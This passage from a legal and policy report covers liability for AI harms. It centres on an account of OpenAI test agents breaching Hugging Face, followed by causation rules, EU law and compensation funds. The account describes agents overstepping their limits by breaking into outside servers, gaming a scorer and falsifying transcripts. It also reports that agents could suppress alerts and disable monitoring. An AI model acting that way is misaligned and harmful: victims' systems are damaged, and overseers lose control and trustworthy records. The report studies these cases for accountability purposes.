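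OpenAI did not know this either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which staff linked to ExploitGym but not yet to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service.

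Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The match was convincing because each company had found the same items separately. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face had still not publicly attributed the attack. OpenAI publicly identified its models on 21 July.

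| Question | What Hugging Face's evidence showed | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI system involved? | Yes: thousands of automated actions from many short-lived machines | Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some use of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Which version? | Unknown | A test set-up of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public product |
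| Who was running it? | Clues: an OpenAI server name and a storage account | OpenAI itself, in an internal test |
| Under what instructions? | A hint: the agents had opened customer datasets that seemed related to hacking tests | A hacking exercise, followed by requests from other agents |

Only OpenAI had the earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but decided it did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. They rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July. A claimant trying to prove carelessness would want these records most, and Hugging Face's logs could not have replaced them.

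### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributed about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

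The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. OpenAI (2026) had said on 21 July that the models were trying to get the test answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept their cheating. The correction doesn't change Hugging Face's loss, but it shows why a developer's first explanation shouldn't be treated as final.

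It is harder to establish what the models were instructed to do. OpenAI had told them to hack, but KQED points out that it had not told them to break into another company's servers. Wijk and colleagues report that the original instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target. Agents then took on work from each other. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt.

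The investigation had substantial limits. OpenAI chose which dates to include and could redact non-public information, although the investigators could say publicly if OpenAI had removed anything important. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the investigators could not run the main model. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice because the data had gaps. Their first set of about 285 transcripts grew to about 1,300.

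Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of those transcripts, or about 7%. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments, but they might have missed subtler ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and acknowledged that they could not be sure it had been honest.

### Incidents that victims may never hear about

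California alleges that only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control OpenAI reported to the state were public by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI told CBS News that since the Hugging Face attack it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

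If the allegation is correct, more than 50 incidents were unknown to the public. Some may have had no outside victim because the agent never left OpenAI's systems, and in others OpenAI may have told the affected companies privately. But an outsider can't tell which cases these are, and a company with poor logs might not know that an agent had entered its servers. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) describes the break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed them.

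### Tools for tracing an agent

**Activity logs** are time-stamped lists of what a system did. The freight company's logs might show the internet address of the attacking server, and the cloud provider that owned the server might be able to identify the customer renting it. That would help establish who was running the agent, but not which model it used. The developer's logs could show that a particular model sent a command at the same second the freight company's logs recorded one. This works only if both companies still have their logs and their clocks agree. The transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times approximately.

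**Signed records** carry a signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature shows which key holder signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. A signed record can still be false, because an agent could falsify a command's output before the system records and signs it. A developer therefore needs a second log, for example of network traffic, on a machine that its agents can't reach. California says OpenAI disclosed in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reports.

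**Agent identifiers**, like number plates, help people find out who is behind an agent. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes the Agent Name Service, a project the Linux Foundation launched for this purpose in November 2026. An identifier is useful when an agent presents its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, which could have led an investigator to innocent account holders. A website can refuse agents without identifiers, but that doesn't stop an agent from breaking in.

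**Output watermarks** are statistical patterns in a model's text that can identify the model but not the person running it. In one common design, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as "green" before each word, and the model slightly favours green words. A 200-word text without a watermark would contain about 100 green words, and the chance of it containing at least 140 is less than one in ten million. But a ten-word text without a watermark has a 17% chance of containing at least seven. Watermarks therefore work better for long messages than for short hacking commands, where a model also has little choice of words.

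**Model fingerprints** are characteristic patterns in a model's behaviour, such as its answers to a set of unusual questions. They are most useful when an investigator can question the suspected model directly. The freight company usually has only traces of what the agent did, so errors are more likely. Suppose a test correctly identifies the responsible model 95% of the time and wrongly matches each of the other models 2% of the time. An investigator who tests 50 models, one of which is responsible, should expect about one correct match and one false match, so a match on its own has only about a 50% chance of being right.

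### Harder cases

Hugging Face's case was unusually easy in one respect: the developer was also running the agents. If the freight company's attacker had used an open-weight model on a rented server, the developer would have had no logs of the attack. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the model, which thousands of people might have downloaded. The server's rental and payment records would be more useful for identifying the attacker.

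Modified models can also be hard to trace. Somebody can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and enough retraining may also change its fingerprint. A model trained on another model's answers can reproduce some of its traits, so an investigator might blame the wrong developer. Anyone who modifies a model should therefore keep a record of the original and the changes, which companies that sell modified models can do, although criminals won't.

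Agents from several developers could also act together. In the July attack, one agent found working credentials and posted them where hundreds of other agents could use them. All of these agents belonged to OpenAI, so its records covered most of what happened. If a second developer's agents had used the credentials, each company would have held only part of the evidence, and each might have blamed the other. An investigator would need both sets of logs, with synchronised timestamps, to establish which agent did what. How the companies should then share responsibility is a question of legal causation.

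Finally, an agent might have no known operator. Lopez imagines one that copies itself to a rented server and pays for it from its own cryptocurrency wallet. He says nobody has yet documented such an agent, though he thinks current technology would allow it. An investigator could look for the last person known to have run it, but may find nobody. A victim would then need a source of money that doesn't depend on identifying a defendant.

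### The duties a scheme would need

A developer should have to keep logs long enough for a victim to discover the attack and request them. Under a 30-day rule, OpenAI could have deleted its records of 26 May before the July attack began. A 90-day rule would have required OpenAI to keep them only until 24 August, two days before it published its findings. Two years would be a more sensible minimum for logs of internal tests, and the developer should have to keep them longer once anyone reports an incident. The developer should also keep the model itself in secure storage so that an investigator can run it.

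Existing law can protect evidence only after someone knows who holds it. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter in early August demanding that it preserve those materials. OpenAI had identified itself by then. The freight company could not send a similar letter to an unknown developer.

Victims also need prompt notice. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the same day it linked its agents to the attack. But if the deadline runs only from when a developer identifies the victim, a developer could avoid giving notice by not investigating. The deadline should instead run from when the developer has good reason to suspect that an agent has entered an outside system. Three days would be enough for a first notice with the times, server addresses and accounts involved, which the victim could compare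 with its own logs. A fuller account could follow within 30 days.

This would be feasible. OpenAI now aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring finds worrying behaviour. Its response plan covers notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but a scheme would have to make notice a duty. Notice should also go to companies that lost little. OpenAI's review found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services in the July incident, and the owners needed to know even though the damage appeared limited.

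An independent investigator should be able to choose which records to examine, go back for more records, run the model, and publish without the developer's permission, except for details that would help an attacker. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major developers.

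Full investigations are expensive. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. Even without staff costs, that is a fifth of the freight company's $2 million loss. For most claims, it would make more sense to have the investigator search the developer's logs for a few addresses and times, and to reserve a full inquiry for large or disputed incidents.

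If a developer lacks the logs that the scheme requires, and the victim has produced some independent evidence pointing to that developer, the tribunal should penalize the developer by presuming that its model carried out the attack. For instance, the freight company might show that the attack came from a server the developer was renting for hacking tests. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that somebody else had taken over the server. The presumption should cover only the attacker's identity, so the victim would still have to prove its loss and what caused it.

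This goes further than the usual American rule. When a party to a federal case carelessly loses electronic records, the judge can remedy the harm to the other side, but can presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A rule based on intent would do little about a developer that had simply never switched on its logging. Logs falsified by the developer's own agents should also count as missing, because only the developer could have protected them. However, the developer of an open-weight model should face no presumption over copies that other people run.

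### Privacy, security and false accusations

Keeping every log for two years would seriously intrude on customers' privacy if the logs included their conversations. Internal tests usually involve no customers, so keeping full transcripts of them raises fewer privacy problems and makes sense. For public products, a developer could keep a record of an agent's actions on outside systems for two years and delete the conversation much sooner. But the conversation may contain the only proof that a customer ordered an attack. When a victim reports one, the developer should therefore stop the deletion of the relevant conversation, and only the investigator should see that conversation.

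Logs of a hacking test also contain stolen credentials and working methods of attack. The freight company needs only the entries about its own servers. Investigators can be hacked as well. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for publicly available models through a flaw in one researcher's software. As far as METR knows, nobody reached its most sensitive data through its security incidents, but some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle. This risk is a good reason for investigators to work on the developer's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did, though doing so makes them more dependent on the developer's cooperation.

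The risk of a false accusation is the strongest reason not to make the presumption too easy to trigger. An attacker can plant the name of a rival's server in the victim's logs. Mistakes can also affect more than one company. While the attack was still unattributed, Axios reported in an article about it that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. If Hugging Face had publicly guessed, wrongly, that an open-weight model was to blame, it might have given supporters of a ban a false argument.

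A confidential comparison could reduce this risk. The freight company would give only the investigator a list of the stolen credentials and the times of the attack. Developers would search their logs and submit what they found, also in confidence. If one developer's logs contained the same long, random access keys at the same times, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. The investigator would still have to check whether the keys had been public, and would name the developer only after giving it a few days to respond.

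## Proving that a breach caused the loss

Suppose an investigator has matched the stolen access keys, and the developer admits that its agent corrupted the freight company's booking system. The freight company can now show that the agent caused the harm, but it must also show that the developer's breach of its commitment did. To decide this, a judge must compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had kept the commitment. This comparison is called the compliance counterfactual in this report.

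The result depends on which part of the promise the developer broke. If the agent got out through an internet connection that should not have been there, causation is easy to prove, because the agent could not have reached the freight company from a disconnected machine. But suppose the machine was disconnected, and the agent escaped by hiding code in a results file that an engineer later opened on another computer. If the developer's only breach was that the head of security forgot to sign the inspection record, the claim would fail, because a signature would not have stopped the agent.

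Sometimes a breach causes only part of the loss. Under the clause drafted earlier, the developer had to warn the owners of affected systems within three days. If it took ten days, and $800,000 of the $2 million loss occurred after the third day, the late warning caused at most that $800,000.

### But-for causation, foreseeability and misuse

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, asking whether the claimant would have suffered the loss without the defendant's wrongful conduct. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant must show that the loss would more likely than not have been avoided, which means a probability above 50%.

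The test gives an odd result when two causes were each sufficient to produce the loss. If agents from two developers corrupted the same database in the same minute, each developer could say the loss would have happened anyway. California courts avoid this by asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, so both developers would be liable. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces that test to the state Supreme Court's ruling in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). In most other cases the two tests give the same result, since conduct that made no difference is not a substantial factor.

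A claimant alleging negligence must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Judges have some latitude in applying this requirement, and according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), they sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Safety commitments help claimants show foreseeability. A developer that promises to disconnect its machines during hacking tests evidently knows that agents might reach outside systems, so it will struggle to argue later that a break-in was unforeseeable.

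Causation is harder to prove if a criminal deliberately misused the model. Suppose a criminal used the developer's public model to attack the freight company. The developer had promised to filter out hacking requests but had switched the filter off to save money. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant from liability only if the misuse was unforeseeable. The filter was meant to prevent criminal misuse, so this defence looks weak. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. The freight company would also have to pass the but-for test, which could be hard because the criminal might have found a way past the filter or used another developer's model.

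OpenAI is defending itself along these lines against survivors and victims' families who are suing over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too, according to the latest report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

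### What California's AB 316 removes

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing that their agent decided to break in by itself and that nobody at the company therefore caused the harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 created, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not assert that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. The freight company's developer could therefore argue that the agent would have escaped even from a disconnected machine, or that the freight company had ignored a known flaw in its own software. AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and the claimant must still prove causation.

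Judges may find it hard to separate the permitted arguments from the forbidden one. A developer arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did will rely mostly on evidence of how independently the agent behaved. A sensible reading would let the developer show what it could have known before the test, but not let it treat the agent as a separate wrongdoer whose decision broke the causal chain.

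### The chatbot cases have not settled the question

Lawsuits over chatbots will probably produce the first rulings on whether a general-purpose AI model caused harm, but press and legal reports up to late November 2026 describe no such ruling. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge decided only whether the allegations were adequate. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

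OpenAI also failed to stop a federal suit in California over a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The April ruling addressed only whether a similar case in state court should displace the federal one (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026). Most of the other suits are in San Francisco, where a judge coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the claims.

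The parties' arguments in two suicide cases already show that disputes over causation will be about how great the risk would have been without the chatbot. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, OpenAI says that he had serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of a 15-year-old named Mathias Habib, stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his suicide.

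A suit filed in October 2026 comes closer to testing whether compliance would have prevented the loss. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the medicine that controlled her seizures. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for models, firmly prohibits reproducing copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. They argue in their complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

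The parents argue that OpenAI should have made a stronger promise, which is different from claiming that it broke one. They must still show that a firm rule would have made ChatGPT refuse, and that their daughter would then probably have stayed on her medicine instead of getting a similar plan elsewhere.

### Calculating the probability of causation

If the evidence about one incident is inconclusive, statistics may help. The probability of causation is the chance that a loss which has occurred would not have occurred without the breach. If R1 is the risk of loss with the breach and R0 is the risk without it, then:

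PC = (R1 − R0) / R1

In the example of the criminal and the missing filter, companies like the freight company might face a 5% annual risk of a damaging break-in with the filter off and a 2% risk with it on (both figures are invented). At those rates, among 1,000 such companies, 50 would suffer a break-in a year with the filter off and 20 with it on. The breach therefore accounts for 30 of the 50 losses, so the chance that it caused any particular loss is 60%, which passes the more-likely-than-not test.

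The formula can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio R1/R0. The result exceeds 50% only if the breach more than doubled the risk. American courts have used this threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law wanted evidence that a drug for morning sickness had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

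The calculation assumes that the companies in the two situations are alike except for the breach, and that the breach protected nobody. If switching off the filter had spared five of the 20 companies that would otherwise have suffered a break-in, the breach would have caused 35 of the 50 losses, and the formula would understate the probability. The result is also only an average. The probability for the freight company would be higher than 60% if the criminal's chat history showed that two other developers' models had refused to help, and lower if he already had a working attack on his computer.

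An investigator can often repeat an AI incident, unlike a drug injury. Suppose the developer has kept the model, and the investigator runs it 200 times with the promised safeguards and 200 times without them. If the model reaches an outside server in 10 runs with the safeguards and 40 without, the probability that the breach caused the loss is (40 − 10)/40, or 75%. This estimate may be unreliable, because the model might behave differently if it recognises a reconstruction, and the victim may have fixed the flaw it used. Even so, a court would learn more from these runs than from two hired experts who disagree.

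### A real risk ratio from a biology laboratory

Few studies have measured how much AI raises a risk. One of them, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomized trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 people the internet alone and 77 people both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

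The main result was that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

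With a risk ratio of 1.4, the probability of causation is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%, which fails the more-likely-than-not test. But the interval around that ratio is too wide to settle whether the test is met. At the upper end, a ratio of 2.62 would give a probability of 62%, which passes, while at the lower end, a ratio of 0.74 would mean that AI had made success less likely.

The 29% is unsuitable for a real case because the trial compared people who had AI with people who did not, whereas a claimant needs to compare a breach with compliance. The models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off throughout the trial. If a developer broke a promise to keep its classifiers on, R0 would be the success rate of people using a filtered model, which the trial did not measure.

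Success at a laboratory task also causes no loss unless someone intends harm and completes many further steps, and the ratio for one task does not establish the ratio for the whole chain. If a 1.4-fold advantage compounded over three tasks, the ratio would be 2.7 and the probability of causation 64%. The trial does not support such compounding, since Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together. However, so few people finished those tasks that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and developers have since released much more capable models.

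### How the damages rule changes the result

The next table shows what the freight company could collect for its $2 million loss. In the first case, the breach raised the annual risk from 2% to 5%, and in the second from 2% to 2.8%, a risk ratio of 1.4. For market-share liability, the developer has 30% of the market. For strict liability, the risk would have been 1% if the developer had never offered the model.

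| Rule | Risk rose from 2% to 5% | Risk rose from 2% to 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing damages | $2 million | Nothing |
| Proportional damages | $1.2 million | About $570,000 |
| Joint liability | $2 million from any one liable party | Nothing |
| Market-share liability | $600,000 | Nothing |
| Strict liability for offering the model | $2 million | $2 million |

All-or-nothing damages are the normal rule, and they can give developers poor incentives. If each victim lost $2 million, the breach in the first case would have caused $60 million in losses (30 of the 50), but the developer would owe $100 million. In the second case, 28 of the 1,000 companies would suffer a loss. The breach would have caused eight of those losses, worth $16 million, but the developer would owe nothing.

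Proportional damages multiply each loss by the probability of causation, so the developer would owe $60 million in the first case and $16 million in the second, exactly the harm it caused. But some victims of the breach would receive only part of their loss, while other claimants would receive money for a loss they would have suffered anyway. Courts have been cautious about the idea. A California appeal court rejected a version of it in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), though the highest court in Massachusetts accepted one for medical negligence in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). The parties could adopt the rule by contract, or a legislature could adopt it by statute, even if courts do not.

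Under California's joint liability rule, the freight company could collect its whole financial loss from the developer even if a criminal was also responsible. The developer could then try to recover a share from the criminal, who has probably disappeared or spent the money. To collect from the developer, the freight company would still have to prove that the breach was a cause of its loss, so joint liability does not help it in the second case.

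Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The pills were interchangeable, but AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and logs may identify the model that was used. The rule might suit a case in which several developers had broken the same promise and a criminal had used one of their models, but nobody could tell which. Dividing the loss by how much risk each breach created would be fairer than dividing it by sales.

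Under strict liability, the judge compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had never offered the model, rather than if it had kept its promise. R0 falls from 2% to 1%, so the probability of causation becomes 80% in the first case and 64% in the second. Even without a statute like the ARCH Act, courts could in theory impose strict liability by classifying frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a city, but van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts are usually reluctant to add to that category. A claim can also fail under strict liability. The trial by Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, which is the comparison strict liability needs, and a claim based on a ratio of 1.4 would still fail.

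### Presumptions in the EU's new product liability law

European lawmakers have made causation easier to prove for some victims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defects. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states must adopt matching national laws by 9 December. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive.

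A claimant must in principle prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

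The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A voluntary safety commitment is not a mandatory requirement, so breaking one would not meet the first condition. The commitment could still help the claimant, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider how the manufacturer presented the product.

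Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. This second rule should matter most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact rather than just find it more likely than not. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

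Under the directive, a criminal's part in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the victim's own fault may. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of AI models will probably use the defence often, because researchers still struggle to predict how a new model will behave. Member states may restrict this defence for certain kinds of product.

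The freight company cannot use the directive, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they do not use professionally. If the agent had also wiped a family's photographs from a home computer, the family might have a claim. If the damage came from an internal test, the family would face another obstacle, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Both terms refer to supply or use in the Union, so a test in California would seem to meet neither.

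The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped the freight company more. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* notes. The proposal included a presumption linking a defendant's fault to what its AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Companies harmed by AI in Europe must therefore rely on each country's law of fault, which the new product directive leaves in place.

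A contract could give the freight company a similar presumption without new legislation. The clause for outsiders proposed earlier might add:

> If Developer Inc. breaks a duty in Annex A and an outsider suffers the kind of loss the duty exists to prevent, the arbitrators will presume that the breach caused the loss. Developer Inc. may rebut this by showing that the loss would probably have occurred anyway.

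In the open-connection case, the freight company would win unless the developer could show that the agent would have escaped by another route. The developer would still have a defence in the unsigned-record case, because it could prove that the machine was disconnected and that a signature would have made no difference. It is fair to put the burden of proof on the developer, since it has the logs and the model and can afford to run the test again.

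## Financing a compensation fund

The freight company could prove its whole case and still not be paid in full. A large developer can easily afford $2 million. But suppose its agent had copied itself and done the same damage to 30,000 companies, for a total loss of $60 billion. If the developer could raise only $25 billion by selling everything it owned, and its insurers paid another $2 billion, each company would get about 45% of its loss, or $900,000, before legal costs. (These figures are invented.)

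### Why large losses go unpaid

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so even a very rich company is judgment-proof against a large enough loss. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. He argues that no AI developer could pay for a disaster on that scale. A developer's market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because much of that value rests on future profits that the disaster might destroy. Lenders with a claim on its data centres would also be paid before the victims.

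This weakens deterrence as well as compensation. If the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $60 billion loss, the expected harm is $600 million a year. But the developer can lose only its own $25 billion, so its expected bill is $250 million a year. If the possible loss grew to $600 billion, the expected harm would rise to $6 billion a year, but the expected bill would stay at $250 million. The developer would still have a reason to make a disaster less likely, but no financial reason to make it smaller unless it could get the loss below $27 billion.

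Better liability rules alone don't ensure that there is money to compensate victims. The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill, would make every developer that contributed to a model jointly liable for a catastrophe, which might give victims a second defendant who can pay. But the bill requires neither insurance nor a fund, and if one company built the model from scratch, victims have no other developer to sue.

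### What insurers sell and exclude

Insurance adds little to developers' own assets. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a press report that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the true figure was much lower. More recently, Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Specialist insurers estimate the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of Testudo, one of these insurers, said developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. The $2 billion in the example is therefore generous.

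Insurers have two reasons to hold back. They base prices on past losses, and EconoFact notes that they have no reliable data on large AI losses. They also fear that many claims will arrive at once. An insurer with 1,000 fire policies in different towns can predict roughly how many buildings will burn each year, but if 1,000 customers use the same AI model, a single fault could affect all of them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims.

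Some insurers are also excluding AI risks from ordinary policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, released optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that the main exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes a narrower version that removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers that file these exclusions want the option to use them, but have not necessarily added them to customers' policies.

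These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If a warehouse's AI agent damages a freight company's database, the warehouse's insurance may not cover the claim, and the freight company will have more reason to pursue the developer.

The freight company might do better with its own cyber insurance. Leading cyber insurers now expressly cover security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), but a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. That is a quarter of the freight company's loss. Some policies also exclude failures that affect many customers at once, which is when the developer is most likely to run out of money.

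A developer can set aside its own money to compensate victims. OpenAI has considered a "captive", an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive could reserve money for victims before other creditors claimed it, but it would add no money from outside the developer. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' funds to settle lawsuits.

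### Charging a whole industry after an accident

Congress dealt with a similar gap in 1957, when insurers could not cover the worst nuclear accidents, by passing the Price-Anderson Act. The Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all damages that courts award to the public, paid from two layers of coverage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the amounts as of July 2025.

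The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. The premium for a single-reactor site averages about $1.1 million a year. If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, the licensees of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. If an accident caused $2 billion in damage, the site's insurance would cover $500 million and the licensees would pay the remaining $1.5 billion, or about $15.8 million for each reactor, however far it was from the accident.

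The second layer can provide about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge brings the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing above that limit, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims.

Reactor owners have promised to pay the $15 billion but have not yet paid it into a fund. The law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but victims may have to wait for compensation.

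Developers could adopt the first layer fairly easily. Price-Anderson requires nuclear operators to buy the maximum insurance the market offers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* recently raised that amount from $450 million. A legislature could likewise require developers to buy as much AI cover as insurers will sell, even if that is only a few hundred million dollars at first. This requirement would also give victims something in return for the new AI exclusions. American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but they do so because Price-Anderson covers them.

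The second layer would be harder to copy because there are so few leading developers. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. The nuclear scheme also charges every large reactor the same amount, so a careful owner gets no discount when another owner has an accident.

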